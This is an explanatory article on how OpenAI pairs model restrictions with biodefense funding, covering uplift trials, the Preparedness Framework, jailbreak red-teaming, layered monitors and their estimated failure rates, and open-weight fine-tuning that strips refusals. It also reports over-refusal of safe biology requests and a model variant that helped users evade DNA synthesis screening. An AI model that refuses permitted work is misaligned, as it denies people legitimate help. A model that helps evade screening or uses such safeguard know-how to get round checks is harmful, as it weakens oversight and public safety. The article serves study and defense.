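# How OpenAI combines model restrictions and support for biodefense in its approach to AI biorisk

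## The January 2024 study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological threats

Biology is a dual-use science, meaning it can be used for good or harm. A researcher who can build a virus from its genetic sequence can use that skill to make a vaccine or a gene therapy, but a malicious group could use it to make a pathogen. As chatbots became good at explaining biology, scientists and governments began to worry that they would teach dangerous skills to people who lack them. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, restricts what its general models will say about dangerous biology. It also supports biodefense, which means measures to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. A vaccine or an early warning helps against a pathogen regardless of who made it or what tools they used, whereas a restriction affects only the people who use the restricted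 model.

The case for restriction rests on uplift, which is the improvement in a person's performance on a task when an AI model is added to the resources they already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the term covers both good and bad uses. A model that only repeats what a person could have found with a search engine gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

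The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring severe risks from its models and deciding what safeguards a release needs. OpenAI (2023) published a beta version on December 18, 2023, six weeks before the study. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 15, 2025, and is still in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document for regulators in California and the European Union, repeats the biology threshold and commits the company to keeping the Preparedness Framework alongside it. In 2026, OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework to the hacking abilities of its Astra model.

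Under that policy, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may not release a High model without strong safeguards against misuse. The definition sets no numerical threshold for how much help is meaningful or how many novices must benefit.

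### How OpenAI ran the experiment

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on January 31, 2024, was an early attempt to measure uplift. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The company wanted a "tripwire", a test that would show when a model had begun to give people better access to dangerous information than the internet did.

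OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, it randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4, then its leading model. All 100 participants were US citizens or permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement.

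Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and wrote a research task for each. Every participant did all five tasks in random order during a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a working plan.

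A virologist at Gryphon Scientific scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out), and innovation (whether it went beyond known methods). The virologist did this without knowing whether the participant had access to GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The other two measures were the time each task took and participants' own ratings of its difficulty.

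An important scoring rule was that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task, because in practice the early failure would have ended the attempt. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that someone who made a single early error could therefore score about as low as someone who had found nothing useful. The rule is less realistic for an attacker who has months to correct mistakes than for one who never goes back to correct them.

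The experts and students also used different versions of the model. OpenAI gave the experts a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and they worked under supervision at a secure site where staff had taken away their phones. The students used the standard GPT-4, which refuses many such questions, and they spent some of their time trying to get around its safety mechanisms. A rough automated search found refusals, or technical errors that looked like refusals, in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A smaller gain among students would not prove that refusals work, because the students also knew less biology and the study's design gives no way to separate the two effects. Adding a fifth group, of experts using the standard model, would have helped to separate them.

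### The results, and the argument over significance

With GPT-4, the experts' mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points on the 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI cautioned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect longer answers, because a model writes everything down while a person searching the web often leaves out details they have found. On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts without it. The model made no clear difference to innovation, the time taken or how hard people found the work.

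None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift". The interpretation of the study depends on this correction.

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, a threshold written as 0.05. With many tests, some will pass by chance. For example, five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests (an illustrative count, not OpenAI's own). If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 50 = 0.001 in this example. This lowers the probability of any false positive to about 5%, but a real effect must then be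 very large, or the sample very big, for the result to count as significant.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction. The footnote gives no p-value and does not make clear whether the difference is for the experts, the students or both.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based a critique on that footnote. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for cases in which a researcher runs many unrelated tests with no prior hypothesis and reports whichever one succeeds. OpenAI had a single obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and nine of the ten accuracy comparisons pointed that way. Marcus called the correction "needless and inappropriate" and thought it had led the company, probably by accident, to understate the danger.

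Some of his supporting arguments are weaker. He likened the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coins landing the same way, a 1-in-32 event. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if chance had put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised all five scores together. He also noted that on formulation, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, the score OpenAI had set as a level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. But if five such scores were split at random between two groups of 25, at least four would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

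Marcus is right on the main point, and OpenAI partly agreed. The company wrote that standard statistics guard against false positives, but that when a test is meant to give early warning, missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. A test this strict, on groups this small, could detect only very large effects, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that GPT-4 doesn't help. An unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped experts somewhat with finding and assembling information, but the study was too small to measure how much. Marcus wanted a larger group of experts and a single test of accuracy chosen in advance.

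### What the experiment left open

Even a clear finding that GPT-4 made answers more accurate would have left largely open whether it helps people create a biological threat. Participants wrote answers but did not make anything, and OpenAI stated that information alone is not enough to create such a threat. GPT-4 ran without web browsing or data analysis tools, either of which could have made it more useful. Participants also worked alone, though groups have carried out some past attacks. The tasks covered only known threats, so the study did not test whether a model might help design a new one.

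It was also unclear how much uplift would be dangerous. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning but acknowledged that it had no good way to convert scores into risk. A gain of 0.88 points might make a great difference to an attacker who was already close to succeeding, but none to one who would fail at the lab work anyway.

The study's most useful finding was that participants had less trouble than OpenAI expected in finding step-by-step protocols and troubleshooting advice online, even for quite dangerous agents. Because bioterrorism has nonetheless been rare, OpenAI inferred that something other than a lack of information usually stops people, most likely the difficulty of getting access to a laboratory and the skill to work in one.

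If that is right, it weakens the usual case for restriction. A chatbot that refuses to recite a protocol keeps little from someone who can search for it. It can still withhold help that a search engine does not give, such as spotting an error in a plan or working out why an experiment failed. Such help bears directly on laboratory skill, so a model that became good at it would matter much more than one that only had broad knowledge. The finding also supports defenses at the physical steps, such as synthesis screening, in which DNA and RNA makers check what customers order and who they are. OpenAI added that the bottleneck could ease without any change in AI, for instance if cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, became widespread.

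Other early work was largely inconclusive. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan attacks with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference between their plans. As Walsh recounts, RAND later added a team with long experience with language models, which scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. RAND's researchers concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

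In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature and judged it immature and often speculative. They compared four studies on planning with chatbots. One had no internet-only group, and another was a model developer's report of "minor uplift" with few details of method. Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of the four. The reviewers argued that researchers should examine the whole chain from intention to release, because better access to information may make little difference if most people still fail at later stages. They concluded from the evidence published at the time that current models posed no immediate risk. Several of them worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in that conclusion, but the gaps the review listed were real.

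Walsh had said that a company that tests its own product will always face suspicion, but that outsiders rarely get models that don't refuse requests, such as the one OpenAI gave the experts in its study.

### Trials with later models

The 2024 figures describe only a mid-2023 version of GPT-4 and can't be used to judge current systems. Later researchers have kept the basic design of comparing people with and without a model, and some have used it in laboratory studies.

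Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a stand-in virus and gave no protocols, so participants had to work out what to do and which materials to use.

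The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. All ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

The main test was whether a participant finished the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). On its own, this result is very weak evidence about whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and because almost everyone failed, the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the models runs from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

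The rest of the data point toward a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. More people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both this pooled analysis and the total-accuracy test in OpenAI's footnote are more sensitive and show an effect, but the researchers had not committed to either beforehand.

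Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants with access to models had a lower opinion of them by the end, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices had no way to notice the errors.

Results were quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and a little over 17% with models. Novices with models outscored experts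 on three of the four problem sets that had an expert baseline. About 90% of participants showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

The participants in these two studies used many of the same models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so weaker AI is unlikely to explain the smaller effect in the laboratory. A more plausible explanation is that AI helps less with physical work than with digital analysis, which is roughly what OpenAI had guessed in 2024. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same contrast. It also cites newer work in which frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, so physical work may be less of an obstacle than the 2025 trial suggests. Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's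 skill in using them were both improving.

Planning exercises have also grown larger. For the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans on paper, 139 of them in biology. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The participants used either the internet or an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing which came from people with the model. The researchers found no material uplift in biology but did find it for radiological weapons.

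Their definition sets a threshold in advance, which OpenAI lacked in 2024. To count as material, a gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the length of the scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. By that standard, the 0.88-point gain among OpenAI's experts would have been slightly too small even if it had been significant. But the 10% threshold is a convention too, and nobody has shown that gains below it are safe.

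Some developers still base their decisions on less evidence. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial had no laboratory work and too few people for statistical significance. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, another company's model, whereas OpenAI had used the open internet as its baseline. Reflection's comparison shows whether one more release increases the risk, but not how much AI as a whole already helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Reflection was still in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

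## The June 2025 plan and the restrictions that followed

OpenAI tightened its restrictions before trials like these had settled how much its models help. On June 18, 2025, it forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its upcoming models would reach High capability. It wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. The company also conceded that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make bioweapons. It considered access to laboratories and materials still a barrier, but not an absolute one.

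Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* reported that he was more worried about amateurs copying known threats than about anyone creating new ones. He said safeguards that stopped 99% of harmful uses would not be enough and that the company needed "near perfection".

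### The layers of restriction

The plan starts with model-level safeguards, with OpenAI training its models to refuse openly harmful requests. On dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, the models give the general public high-level explanations but leave out step-by-step instructions and the laboratory troubleshooting that a search engine mostly can't provide.

OpenAI has system-level safeguards outside the model. Monitors run on every product that uses a frontier model and block any response that looks unsafe. A blocked response triggers an automated review and, where needed, a human one. OpenAI can then suspend the account, investigate the user and, in the worst cases, notify the police.

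The company also hires red teamers, who try to break the safeguards as a determined attacker would. For the most sophisticated tests, OpenAI pairs people who are good at manipulating models with biologists, because few people can both manipulate a model and judge whether its biology answers are dangerous.

The last layer protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A thief who copied them could run the model without OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI limits who can reach the weights, controls what data can leave its systems, and runs a program to detect threats from insiders.

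OpenAI had already applied early versions of these measures to o3 and other models it judged to be below High, partly to fix problems in its human review process. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release a High model. A group of senior staff advises them on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a board committee oversees the process.

### Why OpenAI treats restriction and preparedness as complements

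These layers cover only OpenAI's models. The company acknowledged in the post that other developers might not take the same precautions, and that the world might soon have widely accessible AI with biological skills and better tools for making DNA. It therefore called for defenses outside AI models: stronger synthesis screening, earlier detection of new pathogens, infrastructure hardened against biological threats, and investment in biosecurity. It planned to give vetted institutions more helpful models for work on diagnostics and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. It also encouraged founders to start biosecurity companies and announced a biodefense summit for July.

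This argument works only if restrictions by one company achieve something even when others don't follow. Once an equally capable model is available without restrictions, an attacker can use that one instead. OpenAI's restrictions then mainly delay misuse, and their value depends on what defenses governments and companies build in the meantime. Screening, for example, needs the cooperation of DNA makers and probably a law, neither of which OpenAI controls.

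The argument also assumes that restrictions on the public do not seriously slow the people building defenses. Restriction and support for biodefense conflict most directly here, because vaccine developers may need the same dual-use help that the restrictions block. OpenAI's answer is trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. But any approved user could misuse those capabilities, so helping defenders this way weakens the restrictions somewhat.

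A less direct conflict is that a company could use better outside defenses to justify releasing riskier models. OpenAI did not argue this in the post. It did say that safety and security would become sectors that pay off for investors, and it has a commercial interest in biodefense work that uses its models. Better detection would still be useful despite that interest, because it would also help against natural outbreaks.

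### ChatGPT agent, the first High model

A month after the post, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with a High classification for biological risk. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It applied the classification as a precaution, because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and a series of small improvements could push a model over it.

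OpenAI worked with outside experts to map how someone might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon and where AI could help. They concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. OpenAI's safeguards therefore concentrate on preventing "universal" jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer many different questions that its developer trained it to refuse. The safeguards are also meant to catch the attacker before the project is finished.

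Two monitors check all the agent's traffic. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then assesses whether each response is safe to show. With its training alone, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time to prompts written by red teamers with relevant PhDs. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have flagged in a separate set of deliberately hard cases.

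If the two layers failed independently at these rates, about 2% of difficult attempts would get past both (0.121 × 0.162 ≈ 0.02). The true figure could be higher, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. Ordinary users rarely try anything so difficult, but an attacker would, and a 2% failure rate is well short of Heidecke's "near perfection". The safety case therefore relies heavily on the attacker having to succeed many times without losing the account.

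AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent critique, doubted that OpenAI could stop users from persistently jailbreaking the system and expected banned users to return with other accounts. OpenAI has measures against returning users. It also ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, which flagged every active red teamer, and staff banned them all. But those testers were attacking the system intensively, so the exercise is weak evidence that OpenAI would notice a more patient attacker.

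The UK government's AI Security Institute identified seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent, using internal information that an ordinary attacker would not have. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, but judged it more resistant than comparable models. OpenAI said it had patched all seven universal attacks. AI Lab Watch noted that once a company has fixed the known vulnerabilities, outsiders can't easily tell how hard the next one is to find.

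OpenAI also ran a small uplift test, in which people with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took one-hour written quizzes about two known biological agents. Average scores with ChatGPT agent were 50.5% on one quiz and 36.9% on the other, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% without any language model. OpenAI designed the test to detect only a large effect, meaning a gap of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The results make an effect that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

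In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a consultant to the nonprofit NTI's biosecurity program, praised the precautionary classification as a model for other developers but asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks in practice. AI Lab Watch was less sure that OpenAI had acted early. The o3 model, released in April 2025, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had never explained why that did not amount to meaningful help for a novice. If o3 had already reached the High threshold, the full safeguards came about three months late.

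OpenAI has since used the High classification routinely. The reasoning version of GPT-5 received it, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in the family as High, including the cheapest.

### What the restrictions cost biologists

OpenAI chose to accept a good deal of over-refusal, which means declining requests that were safe to answer. It acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses, and thought they were more likely to refuse harmless questions than to let dangerous answers through. The agent's reasoning monitor had a precision of 64.7% on the hard cases, so about a third of what it flagged there should have been allowed. The rate in normal use could be very different, because the test deliberately included borderline material.

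The 16 biologists on the red team, all with relevant PhDs, reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious in safe conversations about biology. OpenAI had asked them to look for dangerous answers, so their reports can't be used to work out how often the agent was too cautious. They also don't show how often refusals slow down working scientists.

SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped run one of the novice trials, has tested a later model for both kinds of error. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. On these clear cases, failing to refuse high-risk prompts was a bigger problem than refusing safe ones.

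Most of the burden on researchers probably falls between those extremes. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent put any substantial help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent in a "high risk dual use" category, even when the purpose is a vaccine or a therapy. If a virologist asks for such help and gets only a general answer, the system is working as OpenAI intended. A more accurate monitor would not help the virologist, but trusted access might.

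With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began to vary the rules by user, training the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people it had flagged as potentially high risk. This could spare most biologists some unnecessary refusals, but anyone flagged by mistake would be refused help with more requests than before.

### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards disappear when OpenAI publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where OpenAI can't monitor conversations or ban users. OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025, less than three weeks after it released ChatGPT agent. It had postponed the release in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could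 retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI couldn't revoke access or add protections afterward.

OpenAI therefore tried to measure the worst that an attacker could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled adversary with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They retrained the larger model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero, and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology. The retrained model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an existing open model, with web browsing.

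Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. They had not retrained the competing models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger.

Even so, the finding that gpt-oss stayed below High depends on o3 having been below High, which AI Lab Watch disputed. OpenAI also warned, when assessing ChatGPT agent, that increases which look minor one at a time can add up to a dangerous model, yet it was partly reassured by how little gpt-oss added to existing open models. If every developer reasons that way, open models can become steadily more dangerous even though each release seems to add little.

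METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the model.

The choice of training data is one safeguard that remains in place when a model's weights are released. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. But Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found about the same performance in biology. The reduction therefore had no substantial effect, though stricter filtering might.

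OpenAI later published open-weight models for classifying unsafe content, which other companies can adapt to their own rules, as heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model* describes. These help responsible developers rebuild the missing monitors, but an attacker running a private copy of an open model would leave the classifiers out. So for open models, OpenAI depends much more on the outside defenses it called for in June.

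### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026, and again treated it as High in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, is the clearest public account of how each layer of safeguards works separately. SecureBio tested some versions of the model with every safeguard that ordinary users would meet, one with the biology classifiers switched off, and one with no biological safeguards.

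With classifiers off, the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. This was about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score. The result excludes questions the model refused, so it reflects what the model knows rather than what the public can get from it. However, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two pandemic scientists who tested a version without safeguards and found it weak at coming up with new biological threats.

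The more important result came from a benchmark that tests whether a model will help someone get around synthesis screening. With classifiers off, the early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced the hazardous material with a harmless one and then helped, but SecureBio warned that the advice could still apply to the hazardous material.

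SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI sent it updated versions on November 6. The updated variant refused every request even with classifiers off. Every version with production safeguards refused every request, both before and after the update.

So the public would probably have been protected on this task even without the fix, which is the purpose of having several layers. But because of these layers, anyone who tested only the finished product would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to suspect that the model's own training had stopped working on this task. SecureBio pointed out that attackers might jailbreak the classifiers and that OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's training would be the main protection left. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI itself had seen the model become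 less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted what the model refuses in response.

The benchmark also bears on the argument that model restrictions and outside defenses complement each other, because screening is one of the defenses OpenAI wants to strengthen. The version of the model without safeguards scored 69.8% on the task. If a model's restrictions fail, the model may also help to weaken screening, so the two protections are less independent than they look. The danger has limits, since the method GPT-5.6 Sol found in a similar test by SecureBio would have been inconvenient to use in practice, and DNA makers can also check who their customers are.

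### Whether voluntary safeguards are enough

SecureBio could report the fault, but only OpenAI could decide whether to fix it before release. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that companies should not have that much discretion. He was responding to the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies had signed in October. The accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight, but companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

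Panjabi wants governments and companies to agree in advance on specific warning signs and a specific response to each. In 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, he advised against alerting the president because officials had already chosen sustained spread between people as their trigger and had seen no sign of it.

For AI, he proposed three triggers. If someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert, independent evaluators should test models before release. If someone orders a dangerous DNA sequence designed by AI, biological design tools should include watermarking and tracing. And if AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, screening should expand at DNA makers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers.

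OpenAI could reply that its Preparedness Framework already ties an action to a trigger, since it can't release a High model without strong safeguards. It classified ChatGPT agent as High before it had proof of danger, and it gave outside testers access that no account of these tests describes as compulsory. It also acted quickly when SecureBio found a fault. A fixed legal standard might have been slower to adapt. OpenAI's commitments are also no longer entirely voluntary, given its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators.

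Panjabi's proposals also have practical weaknesses. The trigger of "greatly reduced" experience is about as vague as OpenAI's "meaningful" help, whereas his bird flu trigger was a single observable event. Some of the responses would also have to be in place before the trigger occurs. For instance, officials may not be able to tell that AI designed a DNA sequence unless the design tool had already marked it.

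Panjabi is still right that these decisions rest with OpenAI, which wrote the definition of High, judged that o3 fell below it without fully explaining why in public, and set the limits of METR's review. OpenAI's own argument in June, that other developers may not take the same precautions, also supports him. If they don't, better voluntary safeguards at OpenAI can't solve the problem, and requirements for every developer would address it more directly. In the June post, OpenAI called for cooperation with governments and stronger screening of DNA orders, but not for binding safety rules on AI companies. Panjabi wants much the same thing on screening, and noted that a bipartisan Senate bill on the subject had not moved since January.

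## The biodefense summit, Valthos and other funding outside the models

OpenAI can bring people together and pay for defenses, but it can't make DNA synthesis companies or other AI developers adopt safeguards. It started with a biodefense summit in July 2025, inviting "a select group of government researchers and NGOs" to discuss dual-use risks, share progress, and explore how its models could speed up research. OpenAI wanted closer ties with the US and allied governments, and to learn how AI could help with work ranging from countermeasures to new therapies. The announcement did not list DNA synthesis companies or other AI developers among the guests.

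The summit's results are hard to judge because OpenAI does not appear to have published proceedings, a list of attendees or any commitments. Teran later reported only that participants explored biodefense uses of OpenAI's models and, to some extent, ways to reduce dual-use risks. That may mean the summit focused more on applications than risks, but one sentence is weak evidence. OpenAI's investments in biodefense startups became public three and four months after the summit, and no public account connects them to it.

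### Investments in Valthos and Red Queen Bio

On October 24, 2025, the New York startup Valthos announced $30 million from the OpenAI Startup Fund and the venture capital firms Lux Capital and Founders Fund, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. As investors, they get a share of the company and can profit if it succeeds, unlike donors. OpenAI launched the Startup Fund in 2021 with capital from Microsoft and other partners rather than its own money. The deal therefore shows where OpenAI thinks money should go, but not how much of its own money it is spending.

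Valthos builds software for government and life-science experts. GMX's *OpenAI invests in new AI startup to prevent terrorist bio-attacks* (2025) describes an early warning system that combines biological data from sources such as air and wastewater. Valthos also wants its AI to identify suspicious genetic sequences quickly and help experts update medicines to match. Its chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, formerly ran the life sciences business of the software company Palantir. In *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding* (2025), she argued that the only way to deter an attack is to know when it is happening and update countermeasures.

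Valthos said it would update medicines "in real time", but only the design could happen that fast. Someone still has to manufacture the new drug and, in most cases, test it in people. Little is public about what Valthos has delivered since it launched with nine staff. That doesn't show it has failed, because a company that works with governments may have customers it can't name.

OpenAI led the next investment, a $15 million first round for Red Queen Bio in November 2025. Seetharaman (2025) reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that Red Queen Bio came out of Helix Nano, a company developing mRNA therapies. Red Queen Bio had raised $36 million in total by September 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI*.

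Red Queen Bio's stated mission is to "scale biological defenses faster than frontier AI capabilities grow". TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity* describes a plan to map the threats that AI could make possible and build countermeasures before anyone needs them. The company's AI designs antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can block it. Staff produce the most promising designs in cells, test them in the laboratory, and feed the results back into the AI. An antibody that binds more tightly works at a lower dose, so the same factory could protect more people. In principle, each better generation of AI would improve the designs, so the defense would keep up with the threat.

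The company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses, and plans its first clinical trials for 2027. It wants to cover coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox later. It says it never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens or does dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, doubt that defenses can keep pace in this way. They argue that AI scales offense much faster than defense, because the physical infrastructure for defense doesn't improve at the speed of computing. Red Queen Bio's schedule supports their argument. Even if all goes well, its first trials will start one to two years after its launch, and by then AI developers will have released several generations of models.

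Building countermeasures in advance is a partial solution. If an antibody against a family of viruses has already passed safety trials, much less work remains when an outbreak starts. Olivia Scharfman told *The Wall Street Journal* that attackers can take as long as they like, but defenders won't have years to design a countermeasure. This approach still depends on guessing the right virus families, and on someone paying to manufacture a drug for an outbreak that may never come.

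Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Reuters that "more technology" was one of the best ways to reduce the risk. This is plausible for something like an antibody, which is of little use to an attacker. It is less convincing for general AI models, which can help attackers as well as defenders, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such models.

OpenAI's experiment with Red Queen Bio shows the difficulty. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, published on December 16, 2025, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine method for joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. The researchers used only harmless genetic material. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to propose more. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave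 it no other advice.

The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, which improved efficiency about 36-fold on its own. A new combination of proteins, which OpenAI believed nobody had used together in a laboratory method before, added a 2.6-fold improvement.

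The 79-fold figure applies only to this setup, and OpenAI doesn't expect the new protein method to replace the standard one for most purposes. OpenAI also didn't have human experts try to improve the same method, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 did better than they would have. But it does show that a model could give useful help with physical laboratory work, which OpenAI had suspected in 2024 was the main barrier to misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that the results might have implications for biosecurity and said it would use them in its risk assessments.

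### Grants from the OpenAI Foundation and the company

Some defenses are hard to build a business around. An outbreak warning protects people whether or not they paid for it, so a company would struggle to sell it to anyone but a government. Grants can pay for this kind of work even if it earns no return.

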